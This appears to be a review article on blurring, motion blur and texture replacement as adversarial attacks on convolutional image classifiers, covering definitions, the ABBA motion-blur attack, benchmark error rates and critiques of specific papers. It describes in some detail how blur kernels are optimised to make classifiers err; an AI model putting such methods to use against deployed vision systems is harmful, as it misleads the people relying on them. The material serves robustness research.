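# Blur, motion blur and texture replacement as adversarial attacks on convolutional image classifiers

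## What makes a blurred or retextured image an adversarial example?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "leopard", "vase" or "sandwich". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original label. Most researchers make these by adding finely tuned noise to the picture. Classifiers can also make errors after cruder changes to the whole image, such as blurring it, smearing it as if the camera had moved, or giving the object a different surface, like elephant skin on a cat. Researchers disagree about whether to call such pictures "adversarial", mostly because they disagree about how visible the change may be.

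### How a convolutional network labels a picture

Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The input is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small tables of weights, called filters, over this grid. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right gives a large response where a dark area on the left meets a light area on the right. The network learns these weights during training. Each filter's responses form a new grid, and the next layer slides its own filters over those grids. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grids, so a unit deep in the network responds to a much larger patch of the image than a unit near the start. The last layer gives one score per class,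 a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

Experiments usually use ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Its standard set holds more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). Crowd workers supplied most of the labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made ImageNet the common benchmark from 2010 on. Many experiments also use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

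### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training relies on a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for picture x. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to push the loss up. In the usual version the attacker adds a perturbation d, a grid of positive and negative numbers the same size as the picture:

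maximise J(x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the perturbation (often as the largest change to any single value), and ε is the maximum size allowed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a fast approximate solution. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it.

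Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label a range of pictures "ostrich" that it had previously recognised correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

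Blur does not fit comfortably into this form. It is easier to replace the addition by a transformation T with adjustable settings t:

maximise J(T(x; t), y) over the allowed settings t

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) formulates the problem this way for rotated and shifted images, where t is an angle and two distances. For Gaussian blur, t can be the width of the blur. For motion blur, it can be a direction and a length, and for texture replacement, it can be the new texture and how strongly to apply it.

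The rewriting replaces the norm bound with a range of allowed settings. This matters because the norm is a poor guide to how visible a change is here. Shifting a detailed photograph by a few pixels changes a large share of the pixel values, but a viewer hardly notices. The rewriting also makes the search far smaller. For a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Engstrom and colleagues used, d contains 268,203 free numbers, while their t contains three.

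### What blur and texture replacement do to the pixels

Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of the pixels around it, itself included. The table of weights is the blur kernel, and the weights sum to one, so an evenly lit area keeps its brightness. Take a row of six pixels, three black and three white:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

Average each pixel with its left and right neighbours, with a weight of 1/3 for each of the three, and repeat the outermost pixel at the two ends. The third pixel becomes (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3 and the fourth becomes (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The others stay as they were:

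0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1

The blur has turned the sharp jump in brightness into a ramp. Only the pixels at the edge change, but they change by a third of the full brightness range. That is more than any perturbation budget that keeps noise invisible would allow.

Types of blur differ in their kernels. Gaussian blur uses bell-shaped weights that fall off with distance. Defocus blur averages over a disk, much as a badly focused lens does, and motion blur averages along the path of a movement. All of them weaken high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes of brightness from one pixel to the next, and leave slow changes mostly alone. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) presented a motion-blur attack called ABBA in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, in which an optimiser chooses the kernel's weights.

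Texture is a repeated, fine-grained surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin. Two patches of fur look alike even though they don't match pixel by pixel, because they share statistics, meaning how often thin strokes of a certain colour, contrast and direction appear, regardless of position. Texture replacement keeps a picture's layout but gives it the surface statistics of another picture. When the shape comes from one class and the texture from another, as with the elephant-skinned cat, researchers call the result a cue-conflict image. Unlike blur, which only removes information, a new texture can add evidence for the wrong class.

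### Three strengths of test

A figure for how often blur "fools" a network means little until one knows how hard the tester tried.

The mildest test applies the same transformation to every image, such as a Gaussian blur of a set width, regardless of the model. Researchers call this kind of degradation a common corruption. The test measures how often the model makes errors when no one is trying to fool it.

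A harder test searches for the weakest setting that causes an error on each image. *Foolbox*, a software package for robustness testing (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), includes a line search for the least Gaussian blur that makes the model err, using only the model's answers. Rauber and colleagues measure robustness as the average of this minimum blur across images. A related test tries many settings within a fixed range until one causes an error. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 775 combinations (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles), with rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about a tenth of the picture. This reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard CNN, from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, and that of a smaller network of the same family from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10.

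The third test optimises the settings with the model's gradients. For rotations and shifts, which have few parameters, Engstrom and colleagues found that this was a much weaker attack than the grid, because the loss has many small peaks where gradient ascent gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed this, and also found that a finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly more than the coarse one. By the same reasoning, a plain search should come close to the worst case for a blur with one or two settings. Gradients become useful when the attacker can shape the kernel in detail, since a grid over a separate kernel for every pixel would be too large to search.

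An attack that uses the target model's own gradients is a white-box attack. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term slightly more broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the system. An attacker without such access can compute the images on a different model and hope that they also work on the target, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small non-convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. Their images caused errors 100% of the time on the network they were computed on, and between 2% and 87% of the time on the others, depending on the pair of networks. An attack's white-box success rate therefore doesn't predict how often it will transfer.

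The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. This rate depends on whether the attacked images include ones the model already got wrong. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 misclassified 24% of the test images before the grid search and 69% after it. The attack caused the model to misclassify about 59% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

### How visible may the change be?

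Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observed that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They defined it very broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. A photo blurred by accident would not qualify, because no attacker designed it. Most other definitions are based on the image rather than the intention behind it, and they differ on how visible the change can be.

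The older view requires the change to be nearly invisible. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of a "hardly perceptible" perturbation and argued that a change that small cannot turn one object into another, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. This view is practical because researchers can measure the norm of the change instead of asking people what they see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the phenomenon by a small norm and describes pairs of pictures that look identical to the eye. But Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that, although pictures close in norm look alike, pictures can also look alike when they are far apart in norm.

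In 2018 two proposals dropped the demand for invisibility and asked only that a human keep the label. Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, put it as a pair of conditions on the changed image x*:

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

Here Ω stands for human vision and F for the classifier. The definition has no term for the size of the change. They shifted the hue and colourfulness of all pixels in a picture by the same amount and left brightness alone, trying up to 1,000 random shifts per picture. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7% for VGG16, another standard CNN. The example is persuasive because a blue frog is plainly a frog, but they supported the claim that people still recognise the objects only with sample pictures and the argument that people name objects by shape more than by colour. They did not test it on a panel of viewers.

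*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers may submit any image, with no original to stay close to. An attack succeeds if every judge on a human panel agrees that the picture is unambiguously a bird, for example, and the model confidently answers "bicycle".

Now take a photograph of a dog and blur it until the softness is obvious, and suppose the network answers "sheep". The picture fails the invisibility test at once. If people still see a dog, it passes the same-label test, and this is the only ground on which a visible blur can count as an adversarial example. Widen the kernel further, until the dog is a brown smear. The change is now even more visible, and people no longer answer "dog" either, so the picture qualifies under neither view. Brown and colleagues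 exclude images that are ambiguous or not obvious, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise rules out any image whose true label has changed, or for which a classifier does not have to have an answer. A blur attack therefore has a window to work in, which opens where the network starts to err and closes where people do. A success rate that includes pictures beyond it is inflated. (The gap can also run the other way: *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies heavily distorted images that a model still labels correctly.)

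Texture replacement makes human judgment harder to settle, since viewers may disagree about what the image shows. If seven people in ten call the elephant-skinned cat a cat, the image fails the unanimity rule of Brown and colleagues, but it would pass the label condition in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which uses the most common human answer.

Fazlija and colleagues add a condition about visible changes to the definition of an unrestricted example. People who rate how modified a picture looks must give it nearly the same average rating as untouched pictures from the same source. In a study with 346 participants, three attacks that alter colours and three that use image generators all failed to meet this condition. The study did not test blur. A natural-looking motion blur could conceivably do better than a strange colour, since ordinary photographs are often blurred and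 raters do not compare the picture with its original. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) keeps the looser rule that an unrestricted example must stay faithful to the meaning of the original.

The looser rule seems to suit security better. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The audience will tolerate cropping and other obvious changes as long as it can follow the fight, so the attacker gains nothing by making the changes invisible. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argued more generally in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that real adversaries are unlikely to confine themselves to small perturbations. Some evidence from practice comes from a study, described by NIST, of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that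 the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring the image, without optimising anything.

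## How often does ordinary blur make a network misclassify?

The phishing attackers blurred their images without optimising anything. Whether that works depends on how often a classifier errs when every picture gets the same blur. For convolutional networks, published error rates under fixed or barely adjusted blur run from 11% to 96%. Much of this range comes from differences in the blur kernels, the photographs and the methods of counting errors, as well as in the networks.

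### The first large tests

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four CNNs on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. The networks were a reimplementation of AlexNet, the similar VGG-CNN-S, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They blurred each photograph using Gaussian kernels with standard deviations from 1 to 9 pixels.

All four networks lost much of their accuracy at moderate blur widths. In one example, VGG16 correctly classified a sharp photograph of a Persian cat but labelled it "toy poodle" after a blur of width 2. Some other degradations did far less harm. JPEG compression, for instance, hardly reduced accuracy until the quality setting fell below 10, where 100 is the original.

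Dodge and Karam also compared VGG16's filter responses to the sharp and blurred images of the cat. Blur barely changed the responses in the first layer but greatly changed those in the last convolutional layer. They suspected that the networks look for particular textures, which blur removes.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs. Four of the corruptions are blurs: defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur (as when the camera moves quickly towards the object) and glass blur (as when looking through frosted glass). Gaussian blur is in a separate set that developers may use while adjusting a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the 15 test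 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so they score each network relative to AlexNet:

corruption error = 100 × (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5) / (A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 + A5)

E1 to E5 are the tested network's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A1 to A5 are AlexNet's. The scores for blur were:

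| Network | Error on sharp images | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 92 | 99 | 93 | 91 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84 | 91 | 87 | 89 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 75 | 89 | 78 | 80 |

The numbers in the four blur columns give each network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. ResNet-50's 75 for defocus blur means that it made three errors for every four that AlexNet made. AlexNet's error rate cannot exceed 100%, so ResNet-50's average error on defocused images was at most 75%. AlexNet presumably did no better on defocused images than on sharp ones, where it was wrong 43.5% of the time, so ResNet-50's average was at least about 33%. Because the score pools five severities, it doesn't show how severe the blur must be before the network starts to fail.

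Several years of progress on sharp ImageNet images brought rather little improvement on blurred ones. On sharp images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet. It kept nearly all of this lead when only the brightness changed (a score of 57), but lost much of it under blur. Its worst score on any of the 15 corruptions was 89, for glass blur. VGG-19 was hardly better than AlexNet on glass blur, although it was far better on sharp images.

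Hendrycks and Dietterich reached a similar conclusion about corruptions in general. They computed a second score that subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones, so it measures only the error that the corruption added. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 105, meaning it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. Bigger networks lost less accuracy. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 80.

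### People and networks on the same blurred pictures

These scores don't show whether people could still recognise the blurred pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave the same degraded photographs to people in a laboratory and to three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). They ran twelve experiments with 82,880 human trials in total. One experiment tested blur, also called low-pass filtering, using Gaussian filters of different widths to give eight levels of difficulty.

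People find ImageNet's 1,000 classes hard to use, since more than a hundred of them are dog breeds, so Geirhos and colleagues reduced the task to 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that cut short further visual processing, and then clicked on a category. For the networks, the experimenters summed the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each category and took the category with the highest sum. A network that confused two breeds of dog still got credit for "dog".

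This design made the task easier for the networks and gave people only a glimpse. People still handled blur better, and Geirhos and colleagues count it among the distortions where the human advantage was large. Only five or six people took part in each experiment, but each of them judged many pictures. So at some blur strengths, people could still name many objects that these networks got wrong, which is necessary for a blurred picture to count as adversarial.

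People and networks also made different kinds of errors. As the images got worse, people's answers stayed spread roughly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly assigned images to a few categories, which depended on the type of distortion. Under strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle". An average error rate hides this bias, because a network that overuses one category will look robust on images that belong to it.

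The three networks date from 2014 and 2015, and later models have partly caught up. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a follow-up from largely the same group, drew on 14 sets of human responses.

### The least blur that changes the label

All of these experiments use a preset blur and count the errors. The line search in Foolbox, by Rauber and colleagues, instead finds the least blur that changes the network's label for each picture.

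Suppose two networks each classify the same four pictures correctly when they are sharp. Network A first fails at widths 1, 1, 9 and 9, and network B at widths 4, 4, 6 and 6. A test at width 5 gives both networks an error rate of 50%, provided that a label, once changed, stays wrong. Now suppose that viewers can recognise all four objects up to width 3 and no further. Network A then has two real adversarial examples, and network B has none. The fixed-width test cannot tell the networks apart, whereas the list of minimum widths does so at once. (The average minimum, which Rauber and colleagues use as their measure of robustness, doesn't help either, since it is 5 for both.)

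A label can also change at one width and change back at a larger one. A picture of a dog might be classified as "sheep" at width 3 and "dog" again at width 5. A test at width 5 would record no error, but an attacker could choose width 3. The share of pictures misclassified at one or more widths up to a given limit can therefore be higher than the error rate at the limit itself, and it is more relevant to security.

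Rauber and colleagues warn that most attacks can miss the smallest change that fools a model, making the model look more robust than it is. They recommend running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful change. The risk is lower for Gaussian blur alone, because there is only one setting to search. A bigger drawback is that Foolbox measures the size of a change as a distance between pixel values, such as the mean squared difference. The same blur produces a larger distance in a picture full of sharp edges than in a smooth one. Recording the width of the kernel would be better for comparing the results with human vision.

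### One experiment reports 95%, another 35%

Zhao and Li (2020), in *Blurring Fools the Network*, use Gaussian blur as an attack. An optimiser adjusts the width of the kernel, separately for each colour channel and direction, to increase the network's loss, stopping once the predicted label changes. They tested the attack on 250 ImageNet pictures from five classes (thrones, tractors, mushrooms, turtles and breastplates). With a 9-by-9-pixel kernel, the error rate was 95.2% for ResNet-50 and 96.1% for DenseNet-121.

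Guo and colleagues got much lower rates when they applied fixed blurs as baselines for their optimised motion blur, using ImageNet-compatible pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. A Gaussian blur with its parameter set to 15 fooled Google's Inception-v3 on 34.7% of the pictures, and a defocus blur with a kernel size of 15 fooled it on 30.0%. The Gaussian blur fooled three related networks on only 18.4% to 26.1% of the pictures, and the defocus blur fooled them on 11.1% to 18.8%. Blurring only the background with the Gaussian fooled Inception-v3 more often (18.8%) than blurring only the main object (13.6%), so some of the errors come from losing the surroundings.

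Zhao and Li's optimiser contributed almost nothing to the gap, so their experiment effectively measures fixed blur. They started the optimiser at a width of 10, and report that 98.1% of the pictures for ResNet-50 and 97.6% for DenseNet-121 became adversarial in a single step, before any adjustment. These shares are higher than the total error rates, so they may refer only to the successful attacks. Even then, the unadjusted blur would have made ResNet-50 misclassify about 93% of the pictures (0.981 × 0.952). Zhao and Li also found that the starting width mattered more than the tuning.

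The blur was also much milder than a width of 10 suggests. A true Gaussian of that width reaches well beyond 20 pixels on either side of the centre, but a kernel of 9 by 9 pixels stops after four. The corner of the kernel is four pixels across and four down from the centre, so its weight relative to the centre is

exp(−(4² + 4²) / (2 × 10²)) = exp(−0.16) ≈ 0.85

With 85% of the central weight even in the corners, the kernel is almost a flat average over 81 pixels. The standard deviation of its weights along one direction, which one can call its effective width, is about 2.5 pixels. The same calculation allows a comparison of the kernels in both papers:

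| Blur | Effective width | Network | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian of width 10 cut to 3 by 3 (Zhao and Li) | 0.8 pixels | ResNet-50 | 47.6% |
| Gaussian of width 10 cut to 9 by 9 (Zhao and Li) | 2.5 pixels | ResNet-50 | 95.2% |
| Disk 15 pixels across (Guo and colleagues) | about 3.7 pixels | Inception-v3 | 30.0% |
| Gaussian with parameter 15 (Guo and colleagues) | 15 pixels, if 15 is the standard deviation | Inception-v3 | 34.7% |

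For Zhao and Li's kernels, the widths are those at the start of the search. The last row looks doubtful. Guo and colleagues describe the 15 as the standard deviation, but a Gaussian that wide would smear each point over some 60 pixels, a fifth of the width of a standard Inception-v3 input. It is hard to believe the network would still classify two thirds of such pictures correctly. They say they chose 15 to match their own method, where it is a kernel size, so it may well be a kernel size here too. The defocus result is safer to use, and it makes the contradiction worse because a wider blur caused less than a third as many errors.

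Chance in the selection of photographs cannot explain an error rate near 95%, because with 250 pictures the uncertainty is about three percentage points. The choice of classes might matter more. Five classes out of 1,000 are a weak basis for a claim about networks in general, and some classes are easy to confuse. ImageNet has several kinds of turtle, for example, and a network can easily mistake a blurred turtle for the wrong kind. But such confusion would have to affect nearly every picture in all five classes to produce an error rate of 95%.

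A difference in clean accuracy does not explain enough of the gap either. Guo and colleagues' figures seem to include almost no errors from before the blur, since one weak attack in the same comparison fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on only 0.5% of the pictures. Zhao and Li do not state how many of their pictures the networks classified correctly before the blur. Even if every error ResNet-50 made with the 3-by-3 kernel was there from the start, the 9-by-9 kernel would still have fooled it on 91% of the remaining pictures. Zhao and Li may also have left out pictures that were misclassified from the start, since 96.1% is not a possible share of 250 (240 pictures make 96.0% and 241 make 96.4%).

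Resolution matters because the same kernel degrades a small picture more than a large one. At the standard input sizes, however, the two blurs are about equally strong. An effective width of 2.5 pixels is 1.1% of ResNet-50's usual 224-pixel input width, and 3.7 pixels is 1.2% of Inception-v3's 299. Resolution could explain the gap only if Zhao and Li used unusually small pictures, but they do not give the size.

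Preprocessing is a more plausible explanation. With the pretrained PyTorch networks that Zhao and Li used, the experimenter has to shift and rescale each colour channel by fixed amounts. Without this step, a picture has roughly a quarter of the contrast of the training images. Zhao and Li keep their pixel values between 0 and 1 and do not mention the rescaling. If they left it out, the networks would have been less accurate even on unblurred images.

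The result for the smallest kernel also suggests that something of this kind went wrong. Averaging over 3 by 3 pixels barely softens a full-size photograph, yet ResNet-50 misclassified 47.6% of the pictures, twice its normal error rate on sharp ImageNet images. The 95% in Zhao and Li's paper therefore probably reflects an unusually fragile setup, although a real difference between ResNet-50 and the Inception networks may explain part of the gap. ImageNet-C's range of 33% to 75% is the better guide for ResNet-50 on full-size photographs. Zhao and Li say that their blur does not change what a picture shows, but they did not report testing this with viewers.

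### Blur and current models

Many current systems that interpret images are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and produce a text answer. Most combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model that processes those numbers along with the question. Developers often train the encoder on captioned images from the web, a collection that is far larger and messier than ImageNet and contains many blurred photographs.

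Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of blur alone on two small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and SmolVLM2-500M. Erol blurred the images in 100 samples that both models had handled correctly, using a Gaussian kernel of width 2, truncated to 5 by 5 pixels. Erol rates this blur at about severity 2 of 5 on the ImageNet-C scale. Each model's accuracy fell by three percentage points.

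Three errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 8%. The blur was also mild, with an effective width of only 1.3 pixels. The marking was generous, since a caption counted as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference caption. A model could easily pass after mistaking a blurred poodle for a terrier, which would count as an error for an ImageNet classifier. Erol also compared other versions of Qwen and attributes three points of blur sensitivity to the 4-bit compression, but with 100 samples that is a difference of only three answers.

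In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat older models more broadly. They asked each model to name the central object in photographs of everyday scenes from Pascal VOC, given a list of choices. They then applied seven corruptions (motion blur, defocus blur, four kinds of noise and snow), chosen because models handle them worse than other corruptions. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to an average of 87.3% across the seven, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 90.2% to 87.4%. Only two of the seven are blurs, so blur alone may lower accuracy by more or less than this.

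Chandhok and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to measure how much information about the object remained there. For LLaVA-NeXT, the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 89.7%. This drop was slightly larger than the drop in the accuracy of the final answers, which suggests that the damage happens in the vision encoder and that the language model does not make it worse.

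Erol cites an evaluation by Tu and colleagues of 84 versions of CLIP, a widely used family of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. They found that an encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur, so a result for one vision-language model may not carry over to another with a different encoder.

Heavier corruption still lowers the accuracy of recent models. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) applied noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to standard benchmark images at moderate and severe levels. Their training method reduced the loss of accuracy at both levels but did not eliminate it.

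Vision-language models dropped three to seven points, far less than the older CNNs did on ImageNet, but their tasks were also far easier. Picking an object from a short list or writing a loosely scored caption requires much less detail than choosing among 1,000 classes. Erol's test also stops at a mild blur, while an attacker can widen the kernel until people no longer recognise the object. Running a line search like Foolbox's on these models, and comparing the results with human answers to the same pictures, would show how many of the models fail before that point.

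## What does optimising motion blur add?

A line search over Gaussian blur adjusts only the width of the kernel. With motion blur, an attacker can adjust how far the picture appears to move, in which direction, and how long it seems to stay at each point along the way. Guo and colleagues' attack, ABBA, uses a network's gradients to choose all three. It fooled Inception-v3 on about 65% of their test pictures. The rate was 36% when they optimised only the movement and gave every point along the path the same weight, as a camera moving at a steady speed would. Most of the gain from optimising the blur therefore comes from uneven weights, which are hard to produce with a real camera.

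### A separate kernel for every pixel

The first version of the attack makes no attempt to look like movement. Ordinary blur applies one kernel to the whole picture. Here, each pixel p gets a kernel of its own, and its new value is

x*(p) = Σ k(p, q) x(q), summed over the pixels q around p

where k(p, q) is the weight of pixel q in the new value of p. The attacker chooses all the weights to maximise the loss J(x*, y), under three conditions at every pixel:

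- The weights sum to one.
- The pixel's own weight, k(p, p), is the largest.
- At most m of the weights differ from zero.

The number m controls the strength of the attack. With m = 1, all the weight for each pixel is on that pixel itself, so the picture does not change.

Suppose a pixel of brightness 0.5 has a darker neighbour (0.2) on the left and a brighter one (0.8) on the right. If the weights are 0.4 for the left neighbour, 0.6 for the pixel itself and 0 for the right neighbour, the new value is 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38. If the two neighbours swap weights, it is 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62. The attacker can therefore darken or brighten the pixel, and can choose differently for the pixel next to it. The attacker has no such choice in an area of uniform brightness, because blur leaves it unchanged.

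This makes the per-pixel version very similar to the noise attacks, except that the local contrast limits how far each pixel can change. It also has more free parameters. Each pixel has 15 weights, 14 of which can be chosen freely, so a picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 1.25 million free weights, compared with 268,203 free numbers for additive noise. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the results look like noise and are easy to notice.

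### How ABBA imitates movement

While a camera's shutter is open, a moving object throws its light on one part of the sensor after another, and the sensor adds it all up. Averaging many sharp pictures taken in quick succession gives nearly the same result. ABBA does this with shifted copies of a single photograph:

1. PoolNet, a network that finds the most prominent object in a picture, separates the object from the background.
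2. The object gets one shift and the background another, each with a horizontal and a vertical part.
3. The attack divides both shifts into N equal steps and makes N copies of the picture. In the first copy, object and background have moved by one step, in the second by two, and so on.
4. It averages the copies, using one set of weights for all pixels in the object and another for all pixels in the background.

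For a pixel p, the result is

x*(p) = w₁x₁(p) + w₂x₂(p) + … + w_N x_N(p)

where xᵢ is the i-th copy and wᵢ is its weight in the region that contains p. The three conditions on the weights still apply, and a further one limits the length of the shifts.

With 15 copies, sharing the weights reduces the attacker's free values from 1.25 million to 32: 14 weights for the object, 14 for the background and four numbers for the shifts. The attacker can still produce more than an ordinary smear. For example, if a bright dot moves through five positions, equal weights of 0.2 turn it into a faint streak, while weights of 0.6, 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 turn it into two separate dots.

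The optimisation starts from the unchanged photograph, with shifts of zero and all the weight on the pixel itself. In each round, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and shifts. A shift by whole pixels would have no gradient, so ABBA uses a spatial transformer, which can shift a picture by fractions of a pixel. The attack then changes the weights and shifts by a small step and tests the new picture. It stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture, or after ten rounds.

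Guo and colleagues allowed up to 15 non-zero weights and shifts of up to 0.4 of the picture's size. On a 299-pixel picture that is about 120 pixels, which is large for motion blur. If the optimiser used all 15 weights and the full shift, neighbouring copies of the picture would lie eight pixels apart, and fine structures would appear as a row of faint repeats. The researchers chose these limits as a compromise, because larger ones raised the success rate but made the blur easier to notice. With larger settings, their highest success rate on Inception-v3 was 94.8%.

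### How much the tuning contributes

The main experiment used the ImageNet-compatible pictures from the 2017 competition and computed the attacks on Inception-v3. ABBA fooled that network on 65.6% of the pictures, and the per-pixel version on 89.2%. MI-FGSM, a noise attack that takes repeated gradient steps with momentum, reached 97.8%. So blur is the weaker attack if an attacker can alter the image file and knows the network. ABBA did somewhat better when Guo and colleagues computed it on three other networks (Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception), with success rates from 71.6% to 74.9%. When pictures made for one of the four networks were tested on the other three, success fell to between 29.7% and 44.2%.

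The best measure of what the tuned weights add comes from a side experiment, which compares ABBA with a version that still optimises the shifts but keeps all the weights equal:

| Attack computed on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised movement, equal weights | 36.4% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| ABBA (movement and weights optimised) | 65.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |

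Tuning the weights adds 29 percentage points on Inception-v3 and about 10 to 12 on the other two models. Optimising the movement alone seems to add very little, since it reaches 36.4%, hardly more than the 34.7% that Guo and colleagues report for a Gaussian blur.

The Gaussian figure needs some caution, however, because the blur's success rate on Inception-v3 changes with the network the other attacks target. It is 34.7% when they target Inception-v3 but only 14.2% when they target Inception-v4, whereas a fixed blur should give the same rate in both cases. Perhaps each picture received the weakest blur that fooled the targeted network. The lower rates for the other networks would then measure how well this minimal blur transfers, and a full-strength blur would have fooled them more often.

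Separating the object from the background added little to the attack's success. Moving the whole picture as one, with a single set of weights, fooled Inception-v3 on 62.4% of the pictures, about three points less than full ABBA did, and this version has just 16 free numbers. Blurring only the object fooled the classifier on 21.0% of the pictures, and blurring only the background on 30.9%.

The direction of the movement also affected the success rate, which peaked at around 45 degrees. This is mostly because the limit applies to the horizontal and vertical parts of the shift separately, so a diagonal movement can be about 40% longer than a horizontal one.

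### Blur against networks trained to resist noise

Guo and colleagues claim that their method, ABBA, has a significant advantage against defended networks. The strongest support comes from the results on Inc-v3ens4, a version of Inception-v3 whose training included noise attacks. ABBA fooled it on 48.7% of the pictures and the per-pixel version of ABBA on 72.5%, compared with 17.4% for MI-FGSM.

MI-FGSM is an easy opponent here, though. The same comparison includes TIDIM, a noise attack that optimises the noise over many shifted copies of the picture so that it will transfer better:

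| Attack computed on Inception-v3 | Inception-v4, no defence | Inc-v3ens4 | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 31.2% | 48.7% | 31.0% |
| Per-pixel version | 65.5% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| MI-FGSM (noise) | 47.1% | 17.4% | 6.9% |
| TIDIM (noise) | 75.2% | 47.1% | 38.3% |

ABBA leads TIDIM by less than two points on Inc-v3ens4, but TIDIM leads by seven on HGD, a denoising method that won the competition's defence track. Of the nine defended models that Guo and colleagues tested, ABBA has the higher rate on five and TIDIM on four.

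Three of ABBA's five wins, each by about 20 points or more, are on related networks. Two of these denoise their internal responses, and the third is a comparison network that relies on adversarial training alone. But the figures for these networks look odd. On one of them, all seven noise attacks score between 39.0% and 40.0%, although their rates on Inc-v3ens4 range from 14.7% to 47.1%. That would make sense if the network already misclassified nearly 40% of the pictures before any attack. But then a Gaussian blur of the object alone could not have scored 13.9% on the same network, unless the original errors were counted for the noise attacks but not for blur. Without these three networks, the two attacks are nearly level, with ABBA averaging about 40% and TIDIM about 41%.

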